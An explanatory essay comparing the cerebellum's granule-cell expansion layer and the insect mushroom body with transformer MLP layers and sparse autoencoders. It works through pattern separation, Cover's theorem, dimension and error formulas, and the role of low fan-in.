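# What cerebellar expansion coding suggests about superposition and sparse features in neural networks

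## What do the cerebellum's granule layer, a transformer's MLP layer and a sparse autoencoder have in common?

Expansion coding recodes signals from a small number of input lines into the activity of a much larger number of cells. The best-known example is in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement and contributes to language and reasoning. Signals entering the cerebellum pass to a layer of very small neurons called granule cells, which greatly outnumber the fibres that feed them. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that this expansion helps the cerebellum learn, and theorists have worked on the idea since.

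Artificial neural networks also contain expansion layers, which have many more units than inputs. Each block of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has one called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. To study what a language model represents, researchers often attach another, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in which only a few units are active at a time. They use SAEs because language models seem to represent more properties of a text than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition.

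These layers have similar equations. How much of the cerebellar theory applies to language models depends on whether the layers also do the same job.

### The cerebellar circuit

Signals from the spinal cord, the senses and the cerebral cortex enter the cerebellum along mossy fibres. Each fibre branches and reaches many granule cells, but a granule cell has only about four short dendrites and so takes about four inputs. According to *Network structure within the cerebellar input layer enables lossless sparse encoding*, this number, called the cell's fan-in, has stayed the same through evolution since fish appeared.

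*Expansion coding and computation in the cerebellum* (Sanger, Yamashita and Kawato, 2020) estimates that the human cerebellum has about 250 million mossy fibres and more than 50 billion granule cells. The expansion ratio, the number of units divided by the number of inputs, is therefore about 200. The paper also estimates that there are 200 billion synapses between the fibres and the granule cells, or four per granule cell, which matches the number of dendrites on each cell.

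A granule cell fires only if its combined input exceeds a threshold. Golgi cells, a sparser population of neurons in the same layer, make this harder by inhibiting the granule cells. *Representation learning in cerebellum-like structures* (Rudelt, Mikulasch and colleagues, 2025) describes this inhibition as both feedforward and feedback, because both incoming activity and the granule cells' own activity can activate Golgi cells. The more the layer is excited, the more inhibition it receives. This limits the coding level, the average fraction of cells active at one time, and makes the granule cells' responses less alike.

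The axons of the granule cells, the parallel fibres, reach the Purkinje cells, of which humans have about 15 million. To a first approximation, each Purkinje cell is a readout that computes a weighted sum of the granule-cell activity it receives. Purkinje cells inhibit neurons in the deep cerebellar nuclei, which send the cerebellum's results to the rest of the brain. The dentate nucleus, the largest route back to the cerebral cortex, has fewer than a million cells in humans, so a circuit that widens its input 200 times ends up about 400 times narrower than its input. The models of Marr and Albus did not address this compression, and Sanger and colleagues consider it still unexplained.

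Modellers usually work with the part of the circuit that feeds a single Purkinje cell. In the rat, this part has about 7,000 mossy fibres and 209,000 granule cells, an expansion ratio of about 30. The human figure of 200 is higher partly because of the difference in species, and presumably also because neighbouring Purkinje cells share mossy fibres more widely than they share granule cells, so a local count includes relatively more fibres.

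Purkinje cells receive a further, very different input. Climbing fibres, which come from a structure in the brainstem, the inferior olive, excite the Purkinje cell strongly and seem to carry an error signal. Kawato, Ohmae and colleagues (2020), in *50 years since the Marr, Ito, and Albus models of the cerebellum*, show how such a signal could train the cell. Let h_i be the activity of granule cell i and w_i the strength of its synapse on the Purkinje cell, whose firing is then

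y = Σ w_i h_i

Because Purkinje cells inhibit their targets, the useful output is −y, and learning should bring −y close to some target t. The squared error is (t + y)², and its slope with respect to w_i is 2(t + y)h_i. To go down that slope in small steps of size ε, each synapse has to change by

Δw_i = −2ε (t + y) h_i

In 1970 the neuroscientist Masao Ito proposed, in effect, that the climbing fibre supplies the term (t + y) as the difference between its current firing rate and its resting rate of about one spike per second. The synapses of active granule cells weaken when the fibre fires above its resting rate and strengthen when it falls silent. Experimenters have found both changes. The scheme also requires the downstream circuit to have the right sign, so that a change in Purkinje firing reduces the error. Experiments have confirmed this for eye movements, but it is hard to check for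 most other movements because nobody knows in which few dimensions the learning takes place.

In this account, learning changes only the readout weights, not the code that the granule cells supply to the Purkinje cells.

### The mushroom body of insects

The insect mushroom body, the second standard example in this literature, has the same layout. In the fruit fly it mainly handles smells. Odour signals gather in small knots of tissue called glomeruli, and projection neurons carry them to the Kenyon cells, which correspond to the granule cells. The usual model has 50 glomeruli and 2,000 Kenyon cells, or 40 Kenyon cells per glomerulus. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, which uses newer wiring diagrams, counts 58 glomeruli.

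A single large neuron, the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL), inhibits the Kenyon cells much as Golgi cells inhibit granule cells. A small set of output neurons receives the Kenyon cells' signals, and dopamine neurons, which signal reward or punishment, play the role of the climbing fibres. Rudelt and colleagues report that each Kenyon cell takes input from about seven projection-neuron terminals. Two of the seven may come from the same glomerulus, so a cell can have fewer distinct odour channels than inputs.

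Low fan-in is not universal among insects, however. Jortner and colleagues found that a locust Kenyon cell connects with any given projection neuron with probability one half, so it receives input from about 400 of the 800. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* tries to explain this result.

### One notation for all of them

All of these layers fit, with some strain in one case, the same pair of equations:

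h = φ(Jx − θ)

y = Wh

Here x is the list of N inputs and h is the activity of the M units in the expansion layer. The matrix J holds the input weights, one row per unit, and the number of non-zero entries in a row is that unit's fan-in, K. The thresholds are θ, and φ is a nonlinearity, a function that bends or cuts off each unit's response. W holds the readout weights. Without the nonlinearity (and leaving the thresholds aside), y would equal WJx. Since WJ is another matrix, a readout connected directly to the inputs could then do everything the wide layer does.

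Two earlier papers write the circuits in this way. *Evaluating adversarial robustness in simulated cerebellum* (2020) turns Marr's theory into a two-layer network in which each granule cell has a few non-zero weights at random positions. These weights are fixed, and training changes only the Purkinje weights. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) use a single formula, Wσ(Mx), for both the transformer's MLP layer and a standard model of the fly's smell circuit. (Their M is the matrix J above.) The two then differ only in the nonlinearity and in the source of the matrix, which is random in the fly model and learned in the transformer. In Asghari and colleagues' tests, the choice between a random and a learned matrix mattered most when the layer was narrow.

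Three nonlinearities come up repeatedly:

- ReLU, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero when a unit's net input is negative and the input itself when it is positive. It is a crude description of a neuron with a threshold.
- TopK keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all others to zero. One can think of it as a threshold that moves with every input so that exactly k units pass. Inhibition from Golgi cells or the APL neuron has a similar effect, though surely a less exact one.
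- JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold and passes the value unchanged if it lies above. A ReLU with a raised threshold is slightly different, since it also subtracts the threshold from whatever gets through.

### The MLP layer

Each block of a transformer reads from and adds to a vector, the residual stream, which runs through the whole network. The MLP layer takes this vector, widens it with J, applies the nonlinearity, and narrows it with W. In the classical design, the hidden layer is about four times as wide as the residual stream. Asghari and colleagues note that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters outside the word embeddings.

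Most current models use a gated version, and this is where the common notation strains. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single widening step with two, whose results the layer multiplies unit by unit. In the variant known as SwiGLU,

h = SiLU(J_gate x) ⊙ (J_up x)

where ⊙ stands for the unit-by-unit product and SiLU(z) is z times 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth relative of ReLU. The readout y = Wh stays as before. *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) calls SwiGLU the common choice in modern transformers, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among its users.

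A gated unit multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, which a granule cell in the classical models cannot do. A gated unit's output can also be negative, unlike a firing rate. A gated MLP layer is still an expansion layer, but it matches the granule layer less closely than the older ReLU design does. This matters when a theory of the cerebellum assumes simple thresholds.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

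An SAE does not belong to the language model at all. Researchers run text through a finished model, record the activations at one place, often the residual stream, and train a separate wide layer to rebuild each recorded vector from a few active units. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the equations as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the expansion layer again, with W_enc as J and b_enc as −θ. The second is a readout whose target is the input x. Training lowers the squared distance between x and x̂. The SAE must also keep f sparse. Early SAEs did this by combining a ReLU with a penalty on the total size of the activations. TopK SAEs fix the number of active units, and the JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope 2* use a penalty for each nonzero unit.

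Each unit of an SAE is called a latent, and the full set is called the dictionary. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" for the learned unit and reserve "feature" for the property that the language model is supposed to represent, usually as a direction in its activation space. The distinction is useful because it is unclear whether latents match features.

A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It therefore replaces a computation, whereas an SAE only redescribes a state. Some transcoders also have a direct linear path, W_skip x, from input to output, which handles the linear part of what the MLP layer does and leaves the rest to the latents. Transcoders can be very wide. Those for the Qwen3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 latents each, which for a residual stream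 of 4,096 numbers would be an expansion ratio of 40, the same as the fly's.

### The layers side by side

Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, is convenient for this comparison because its developers have released SAEs for it. According to its model card, the model has 64 layers, each with a residual stream of 5,120 numbers and an MLP layer of 17,408 hidden units. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of every layer. Each SAE is 16 times as wide as the residual stream and uses TopK to keep only the 50 or 100 most active features for each token.

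| | Granule layer (rat, per Purkinje cell) | Mushroom body (fruit fly) | MLP layer (Qwen3.5-27B) | SAE (Qwen3.5-27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (N) | about 7,000 mossy fibres | about 50 glomeruli | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Units (M) | about 209,000 | about 2,000 | 17,408 | about 82,000 |
| Expansion ratio (M/N) | about 30 | about 40 | 3.4 | 16 |
| Fan-in (K) | about 4 | about 7 | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Coding level (f) | low in theory; near 50% in some recordings | low | nearly 100% if any non-zero output counts | 0.06% or 0.12% |
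| Origin of input weights | mostly unstructured wiring, with some plasticity | mostly unstructured wiring, with some plasticity | gradient descent on the language model's errors | gradient descent on reconstruction error |
| Reader of the output | Purkinje cells | mushroom body output neurons | the residual stream, and through it all later layers | a decoder that rebuilds the input, and researchers |

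The MLP layer has an unusually low expansion ratio, about a ninth of the rat's. It is also the only one of the four without a mechanism that enforces sparse activity. Its coding level is nearly 100% because a SwiGLU unit outputs exactly zero only if one of its two sums is zero. Many outputs may be tiny, so the reported coding level depends heavily on the threshold for counting a unit as active.

The biological and artificial layers differ in fan-in, the number of inputs each unit receives. A granule cell receives input from fewer than one in a thousand of the available mossy fibres, while every unit in the MLP layer and the SAE receives the entire residual stream. A gated unit receives it twice, through two sets of weights. The locust's Kenyon cells fall in between, since each receives half of the available inputs.

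The expansion ratio of an SAE also differs from the other three in that whoever trains the SAE chooses it. For the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues released SAEs with about 16,000 latents and with about a million on the same residual stream, and nothing in the language model determines which size is right.

The contrast between a granule layer's random weights and an MLP layer's learned weights is less sharp than in the classical models. Rudelt and colleagues collect evidence that the synapses from mossy fibres to granule cells change with experience. In anaesthetised rats and mice, stimulating the whiskers or face can strengthen or weaken these synapses, depending largely on the level of inhibition. In fruit flies, the input synapses of some Kenyon cells strengthen if the cell is active just after its input and weaken if it is active just before. The expansion layer in animals therefore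 does learn, but what it learns and by what principle remain unclear. Nothing in this evidence resembles the training of a transformer, where one error signal adjusts J and W together throughout the network.

### What a single unit responds to

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have different words for units that respond to more than one thing, and they attach quite different values to them.

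A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to combinations of variables rather than to one variable. Suppose a granule cell receives input from two mossy fibres, one carrying the arm's position and the other a command to move it, and needs both to reach its threshold. The cell then fires only when that command arrives while the arm is in that position. In theories of the cerebellum, this is an advantage because a Purkinje cell can link a response to the combination through a single synapse.

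In machine learning, a polysemantic unit is one that responds to several unrelated things, such as Korean text and academic citations. This is a nuisance for interpretability researchers, who cannot tell from the unit's activity which of the two is present. A monosemantic unit responds to only one thing. *Qwen-Scope* offers a plausible example, a latent for the Chinese language. The latent was highly active when a Qwen3 model slipped Chinese into its answer to an English question, and suppressing it made the Chinese disappear. This shows that the latent affects the choice of language, but does not quite rule out that it does something else on other texts.

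In these two examples, the granule cell responds to A *and* B, while the polysemantic unit responds to A *or* B. This distinction is an inference from the definitions and has limits, because mixed selectivity covers many kinds of combination, including additive ones. Still, "mixed" responses in a transformer are not by themselves evidence that it does what the granule layer does.

### From Marr to sparse autoencoders

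In Marr's codon theory, named after the triplets of the genetic code, each granule cell detects a small pattern of active mossy fibres, and the Purkinje cell learns which sets of patterns call for a response. Albus proposed a similar model. In both, the climbing fibre controls changes in the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells. Marr expected these synapses to strengthen, while Albus expected them to weaken, and experiments have favoured Albus on this point. Marr also thought the climbing fibre carried a teaching signal that the Purkinje cell learns to copy. Albus's view of the signal is less clear, as Sanger and colleagues describe it as an error signal and Kawato and colleagues as an unconditioned stimulus, like the puff of air in eyeblink experiments.

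In 1988 Pentti Kanerva published sparse distributed memory, a model that started from the abstract problem of finding the stored pattern that best matches a noisy query. Each neuron in the model has a fixed address, a string of n binary digits. To store a pattern, the model writes it into every neuron whose address differs from the pattern's in at most d digits. To recall a pattern, it sums the contents of every neuron whose address differs from the query in at most d digits, and the stored pattern nearest to the query dominates the sum.

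Kanerva's model is also an expansion layer in the notation above. If the digits are +1 and −1, an address a and a query x differ in (n − a·x)/2 places, so the neuron is active exactly when a·x is at least n − 2d. The addresses are the rows of J, n − 2d is the threshold, φ is an on-off switch, and the stored contents are W. The model closely resembles the cerebellum, although Kanerva did not derive it from the anatomy. It fits poorly in one respect, because each neuron compares all n digits and so has full fan-in.

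Bricken's (2025) Harvard doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, connects Kanerva's memory to language models. In the opening chapter, Bricken and Cengiz Pehlevan show that recall in Kanerva's memory closely approximates attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between words. The overlap between the neurons near a query and those near a stored pattern shrinks almost exponentially as the query and pattern move apart, and attention also weights its inputs exponentially. Another chapter builds Kanerva's memory into an MLP layer, with additions modelled on the cerebellum's inhibitory cells, to reduce forgetting of earlier tasks. The last chapter applies SAEs to a small language model.

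The common theme of the chapters in Bricken's thesis is sparsity, meaning that only a few neurons are active at a time. Bricken links the SAE chapter to the brain through sparse coding, which comes from research on how the brain represents images, and population coding, neuroscientists' older term for something like superposition. Neither is specific to the cerebellum, so the thesis doesn't prove that SAEs descend from it. The thesis also matches the cerebellar circuit with attention in one place and with an MLP layer in another, which complicates a simple comparison.

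### Shape and function

Kawato and colleagues argue against assuming that all of the cerebellar cortex performs one computation, even though its circuit is remarkably uniform across regions. They point out that the regions receive different inputs and serve different functions, from eye movements to cognition, and that what a system computes is to some degree independent of its hardware. A similar equation for a brain and a language model is even weaker evidence of a shared function than the same wiring within one organ.

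The three layers do different jobs, which the shared notation hides. A Purkinje cell learns from its own error signal, using a code that the granule cells supply. An MLP layer has no such separate learner, since its input and output weights are trained together. An SAE learns to reproduce a language model's existing activations, and the model works just as well without it. A result from cerebellar theory may depend on random wiring, low fan-in or a readout that learns alone, so each of these assumptions has to be checked against the artificial layer before the result is applied to it.

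## Why does spreading signals over many more cells make them easier to learn from?

A Purkinje cell can only add up the signals that reach it. If two situations call for opposite responses but activate nearly the same fibres, changing the weights to correct one response will tend to spoil the other. Pattern separation reduces this interference by recoding similar inputs into patterns of activity that overlap less. Marr and Albus thought the granule layer existed largely for this purpose.

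### A task that two inputs cannot support

Flexing the wrist moves the hand towards the side the palm faces. Suppose a readout with two inputs should activate the flexor muscle whenever flexing would bring the hand closer to a target. The first input, x₁, is 1 if the palm faces left and 0 if it faces right. The second, x₂, is 1 if the target is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. The flexor is needed when exactly one input is 1. This function is called exclusive-or, and *Linear Separability*, a university course chapter, uses it as a standard example of what a single layer of weights cannot compute.

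The proof is short. If the readout fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t, the four cases require that

- 0 ≤ t (neither input active, no response)
- w₁ > t and w₂ > t (one input active, response)
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t (both inputs active, no response)

The second line implies that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t. This contradicts the third line, so no choice of weights works.

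An added cell, h, sums the two inputs and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both are active. The weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2h is then 0 when neither input is active, 1 when exactly one is, and 0 when both are, so a readout with a threshold of 0.5 gets all four cases right. The four cases can be drawn as the corners of a square, where no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The new cell adds a third dimension and raises the corner where both inputs are active, which allows a plane to separate the pairs.

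With more inputs, conjunction cells also reduce overlap. Suppose two patterns each activate 20 of 40 mossy fibres and share 16 of them, an overlap of 80%. Suppose also that there is a granule cell for every possible set of four fibres, and that it fires only if all four are active. The first pattern then activates 4,845 granule cells, about 5% of the total. The second pattern activates only 1,820 of those 4,845, so the overlap falls to 38%.

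*Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) describes how raising the threshold reduces the number of cells that respond to both inputs by a larger factor than the number that respond to each input. But the separation should not be complete. Neuroscientist Evan Schaffer, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *When Less Is More*, points out that if every odour activated entirely different neurons, an animal could not tell that coffee with hazelnut smells similar to plain coffee.

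### Cover's theorem

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many classifications become possible as a readout gains inputs. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, considered a set of patterns, each of which belongs to one of two classes. For P patterns there are 2^P ways to assign the classes. If the patterns are lists of activity in M cells, the number of assignments that a readout with M weights can produce is

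C(P, M) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose M−1)]

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. A threshold counts as one more weight, attached to a cell that is always active. The theorem assumes that the patterns are in general position, which means that in any group of M or fewer patterns, none is a weighted sum of the others.

The proof adds patterns one at a time, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets it out clearly. Take any assignment that the readout can already produce, and add a new pattern. If one of the boundaries that produce this assignment passes exactly through the new pattern, a slight shift can put the pattern in either class, and one assignment becomes two. Otherwise the new pattern's class is fixed and one assignment remains one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of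 freedom, so C(P, M−1) assignments double. Hence

C(P+1, M) = C(P, M) + C(P, M−1)

and repeating this step gives the sum above.

The wrist example has four patterns and three weights, counting the threshold. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible assignments, and the two missing ones are exclusive-or and its opposite. The conjunction cell adds a fourth weight, which raises the count to all 16.

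The fraction of assignments that a readout with M weights can produce for P patterns, C(P, M)/2^P, equals the chance of getting fewer than M heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 100 patterns, a readout with 40 weights can produce about 2% of all assignments, one with 50 weights exactly half, and one with 60 weights about 98%. The change becomes more abrupt as the numbers of patterns and weights grow, so Cover defined the capacity of such a readout as two patterns per weight.

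Cover also showed that the count holds for any fixed set of measurements of the input, including nonlinear ones. A flat boundary between patterns of measurements then corresponds to a curved boundary between the original inputs. The theorem is relevant to the cerebellum because each granule cell is in effect one measurement of the mossy fibres. A readout connected directly to 7,000 mossy fibres could learn about 14,000 random associations, while one connected to 209,000 granule cells could in principle learn about 418,000.

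The second figure is surely too high, because it assumes that granule-cell patterns are in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to data that fill only a small part of the available space. It divides the data into pieces and shows that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans, however many coordinates describe the data. But a curved piece can span many more dimensions than it has degrees of freedom. A circle has one degree of freedom but spans two dimensions, and a curve that keeps twisting can span far more. So a layer of thresholds can raise the capacity even if the inputs vary in only a few ways, as long as it bends them into new directions.

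A readout with high capacity can produce almost any assignment, so it learns little about new patterns from old ones. Cover calculated how often the classes of the training patterns leave the class of a new, unrelated pattern undetermined. In a large network, this happens nearly always with fewer than two training patterns per weight, and a third of the time with four. Animals often need only to respond correctly to a noisy version of a familiar pattern, which is easier.

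### Measuring dimension

Cover's theorem counts every independent direction in the activity equally, even one along which the activity hardly varies. When there is noise, a readout can make little use of such a direction. *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity* (Litwin-Kumar et al., 2017) therefore uses a measure that gives more weight to directions with more variation.

The covariance matrix of a layer records how strongly each pair of cells varies together across inputs. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the activity along a set of perpendicular directions. The dimension of the layer is

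dim = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If M cells are independent and have the same variance v, every eigenvalue is v, and dim = (Mv)²/(Mv²) = M. If the cells are instead fully correlated, their activity varies along a single direction, so one eigenvalue is Mv, the others are zero, and dim = 1. Real layers fall between these extremes.

A more convenient formula needs only the correlations between cells. The sum of the eigenvalues is the total variance, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of all the squared entries in the covariance matrix. For a large number of cells with equal variance, this gives

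dim ≈ 1 / (1/M + ρ̄² + Var(ρ))

where ρ̄ is the mean correlation between pairs of cells and Var(ρ) is the variance of those correlations.

Even weak correlations between cells greatly reduce the dimension. If every pair among 200,000 cells has a correlation of 0.1, the dimension is only about 100. Lowering the correlation to 0.01 raises the dimension to about 9,500. At a correlation of 0.1, adding more cells would hardly help, because the 1/M term is already negligible.

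Without a nonlinearity, the layer's activity stays within a flat space of at most N dimensions, however many cells it has. At most N eigenvalues are above zero, so the dimension cannot exceed N. Thresholds remove this limit because they make the cells respond to combinations of inputs.

### From dimension to errors

The dimension matters for learning because it determines how much the stored patterns disturb one another. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues analyse a Hebbian readout, which strengthens the synapses of cells that are active when the output should be high and weakens them when it should be low. Each of P random patterns has a random label of +1 or −1. If h^μ is the activity for pattern μ, measured from each cell's average, and y^μ is its label, the weights after learning are

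w = Σ y^μ h^μ

Suppose a noisy version of the first pattern arrives. The readout's response contains one term from the first pattern, which pushes it towards the correct label, and P − 1 terms from the other patterns, which push it in random directions.

The useful term has an average size of (1 − Δ) Σλᵢ. Here Δ is the noise that is passed on to the expansion layer. It is 0 if the layer responds exactly as it did in training, and 1 if the response is as different as the response to an unrelated pattern. Each of the other terms averages zero and has a variance of Σλᵢ², so together they have a variance of about P Σλᵢ². The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the square of the useful term divided by this variance:

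SNR = dim (1 − Δ)² / P

If the disturbance has a bell-shaped distribution, which is reasonable for a sum of many random terms, the probability of an error is

error = ½ erfc(√(SNR/2))

where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard way to write the area in the tail of a bell curve. An SNR of zero gives an error of 50%, the same as guessing.

With 50 associations and Δ = 0.2, a dimension of 100 gives an SNR of 100 × 0.64 / 50 = 1.28, and the readout is wrong 12.9% of the time. A dimension of 400 raises the SNR to 5.12 and lowers the error to 1.2%. The larger dimension could instead hold four times as many associations at the original error rate.

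But changing the layer also changes the noise. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) found that a random expansion amplifies the variation among responses to the same stimulus, and amplifies it more when the expanded code is sparser. If a change raised the dimension from 400 to 800 but also raised Δ from 0.2 to 0.5, the SNR would drop to 4 and the error would rise to 2.3%.

### Why the benefit levels off

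In the models of Litwin-Kumar and colleagues, the dimension stops growing much at expansion ratios of about 10 to 50 if the coding level is 0.1. Adding cells reduces the term 1/M, but the new cells take random combinations of the same inputs, so the cells remain as correlated as before. Once the correlation terms dominate, additional cells are largely redundant.

A simple case makes the numbers plausible. The following estimate applies the formula above and is not a result from their paper. Assume N independent inputs, random weights centred on zero, and cells that are either on or off, with each cell on 10% of the time. The summed inputs of two such cells have a correlation that varies around zero with a variance of about 1/N. For weak correlations, the threshold reduces the correlation between the cells' outputs to about 0.34 times that between their summed inputs. The variance of the output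 correlations is therefore about 0.34²/N, or 0.117/N, and their mean is close to zero. This gives

dim ≈ 1 / (1/M + 0.117/N)

| Expansion ratio (M/N) | Dimension, as a multiple of N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 8.2 |
| no limit | 8.5 |

A ratio of 10 yields more than half of the maximum dimension, and a ratio of 50 yields 85%. Going from 50 to 200 quadruples the number of cells but raises the dimension by only 12%. The maximum depends on the coding level. If the cells were on half of the time, the factor would be 0.64 instead of 0.34, and the dimension could never exceed about 2.5N.

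Another way to understand the ceiling is that part of a threshold cell's response is proportional to its summed input, and this part stays within N dimensions no matter how many cells there are. A lower coding level makes this part a smaller share of the response.

The rat's ratio of about 30 and the fly's of about 40 both lie between 10 and 50, the range where the gain levels off. This fits the theory, but the range is so wide that the agreement is not a strong test. The ratio also depends on which cells are counted. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* reports only 2.9 granule cells per mossy-fibre terminal within a ball of tissue 80 micrometres across, but a Purkinje cell collects signals from a much larger region.

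Extra cells may also help networks learn from imprecise adjustments, a benefit the dimension does not measure. *Frozen algorithms* (Raman and O'Leary, 2021) reviews work on learning rules that adjust synapses only roughly in the right direction, as the brain's rules presumably do. Each adjustment has a useful component and a random component that usually does harm. In densely connected model networks, adding redundant neurons made performance more sensitive to the useful component but not to the random one. The larger networks learned faster and reached smaller errors, even when a smaller network could in theory have solved the task perfectly. This works only if the rule does not become much less accurate as the network grows. A rule that changes all synapses at random and keeps the changes that help does become less accurate, because a random change is less likely to point in a useful direction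 in a larger network.

### What the formulas assume

The saturation result assumes random input weights, which are a convenient starting point but not the best possible choice. *Cerebellum as a kernel machine* notes that most theories of the granule layer make this assumption, although it is unknown whether the expansion is truly random. Babadi and Sompolinsky found that sparse expansions do better if the input synapses reflect how the stimuli are clustered, since this reduces the noise within clusters and the excess overlap between them. Rudelt and colleagues review a model in which Hebbian-like learning in the expansion layer lowered the error in later associative or motor learning.

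According to Raman and O'Leary, the specific anatomical predictions in Litwin-Kumar and colleagues' 2017 paper, including the best number of inputs per cell, did not apply when the input synapses were trained by supervised learning. The Simons Foundation's account of the 2017 paper compares the cerebellum to "extreme learning", a machine-learning method that trains only the readout of a random hidden layer. It compares the cerebral cortex, where learning is spread throughout the circuit, to deep learning.

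The formulas also assume random patterns with random labels, which are the hardest kind to memorise because learning one pattern's label doesn't help with any other. Many of the cerebellum's tasks are smoother, such as predicting where the arm will be a moment from now. Xie and colleagues show that dimension alone does not predict how well a readout learns these smoother tasks.

Evidence from animal recordings is mixed on whether granule cells expand their inputs. *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?* describes the first direct evidence that the granule-cell code is high-dimensional and combines different senses nonlinearly, which came after an initial study with negative findings. But Garcia-Garcia, Wójcik and colleagues (2026), in *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry*, recorded granule cells together with premotor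 cortex neurons while animals learned two skills. They found that the granule cells separated the two skills, but within each skill kept the cortex's low-dimensional code instead of expanding it. A granule layer might therefore separate contexts without giving every pattern within a context its own direction.

The assumption of a simple Hebbian readout also matters, as the wrist example shows. Suppose that the four cases are equally common. Adding the conjunction cell to the two inputs raises the dimension only from 2 to about 2.1, because the new cell is correlated with both inputs. If a Hebbian readout learns from each case once, the updates to the weights on x₁ and x₂ cancel, leaving only a negative weight on h. The readout then responds identically to three of the four cases and gets one of them wrong. An error-correcting rule, like the climbing-fibre rule, can solve the task by finding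 the weights 1, 1 and −2. The Hebbian readout succeeds if the layer instead has four cells, one for each combination of the inputs, which gives a dimension of 3.

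## Why does each granule cell need only about four inputs?

A granule cell has between two and seven inputs, most often four. A Purkinje cell in the rat receives input from about 209,000 granule cells, so neurons in general are not limited to so few.

One input is too few because, if the mossy fibres are on or off, a cell with a single input can only copy it, and the readout gains nothing. The wrist task needed a cell with two inputs. Its function, exclusive-or, is the smallest case of parity, which is 1 if an odd number of inputs is active and 0 otherwise. A readout whose cells have K inputs each cannot compute the parity of K + 1 inputs, however many cells it has. Dorrell and Latham (2026), in *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*, cite work on a milder form of this limit, in which networks with low fan-in learn functions of a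 few inputs more easily than functions of many.

### Counting the combinations

A simple reason to have more than two inputs is to make the cells different from one another. Suppose that each of M cells draws K inputs at random from N fibres. There are (N choose K) possible sets, and about M²/2 pairs of cells, each of which coincides with probability 1/(N choose K). The probability that all the cells draw different sets is therefore

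P ≈ exp(−M² / (2 × (N choose K)))

This is the birthday problem, with cells in place of people and input sets in place of birthdays.

| Fan-in (K) | Cerebellum (N = 7,000, M = 209,000) | Fruit fly (N = 50, M = 2,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
| 3 | 0.68 | nearly 0 |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | nearly 1 | 0.39 |
| 6 | nearly 1 | 0.88 |
| 7 | nearly 1 | 0.98 |

The probability comes close to 1 at a fan-in of four in the cerebellum and seven in the fly, which are the usual anatomical values. But the test is too strict, because it requires every cell to have a different set of inputs. At a fan-in of two, we would expect about 890 pairs of the 209,000 granule cells to share the same inputs. More than 99% of the cells would still have a set of their own, and the duplicates would hardly affect a readout.

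Estimates for the fly also vary between studies. Elkahlah, Rogow and colleagues (2020) report 54 glomeruli and an average of five claws per Kenyon cell in *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body*. A claw is the dendrite ending that grips one input terminal. The number of claws varies from about three to about seven between types of Kenyon cell. With 54 glomeruli and five inputs per cell, the probability that every cell has a different set of inputs is only 0.53, but the expected number of pairs of cells with the same set is less than one. Partial overlap is much more common, so it matters more than exact duplicates, which don't limit the code.

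### Shared inputs and the wiring budget

If two cells have two inputs each and share one, their summed inputs have a correlation of 1/2. If they have four inputs each and share one, the correlation is 1/4. Raising the fan-in, K, therefore means that more pairs of cells share an input, but each of those pairs shares a smaller fraction of its inputs. As long as K is small compared with N, these effects nearly cancel, and the average squared correlation between the summed inputs stays near 1/N.

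The threshold gives the higher fan-in an advantage because it weakens small correlations by a larger factor than large ones. For cells active 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between the summed inputs becomes about 0.25 between the outputs, while a correlation of 0.1 becomes 0.037. Many weak overlaps therefore do less harm than a few strong ones, so more inputs improve the code up to a point.

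More inputs per cell also make the cells' sums more alike on average. If every connection is excitatory and equally strong, the mean correlation between sums grows as K/N, where K is the number of inputs per cell and N is the total number of available inputs. With all-to-all wiring, every cell would receive the same sum. Inhibition can subtract the common part, but it can't restore differences that the wiring has removed.

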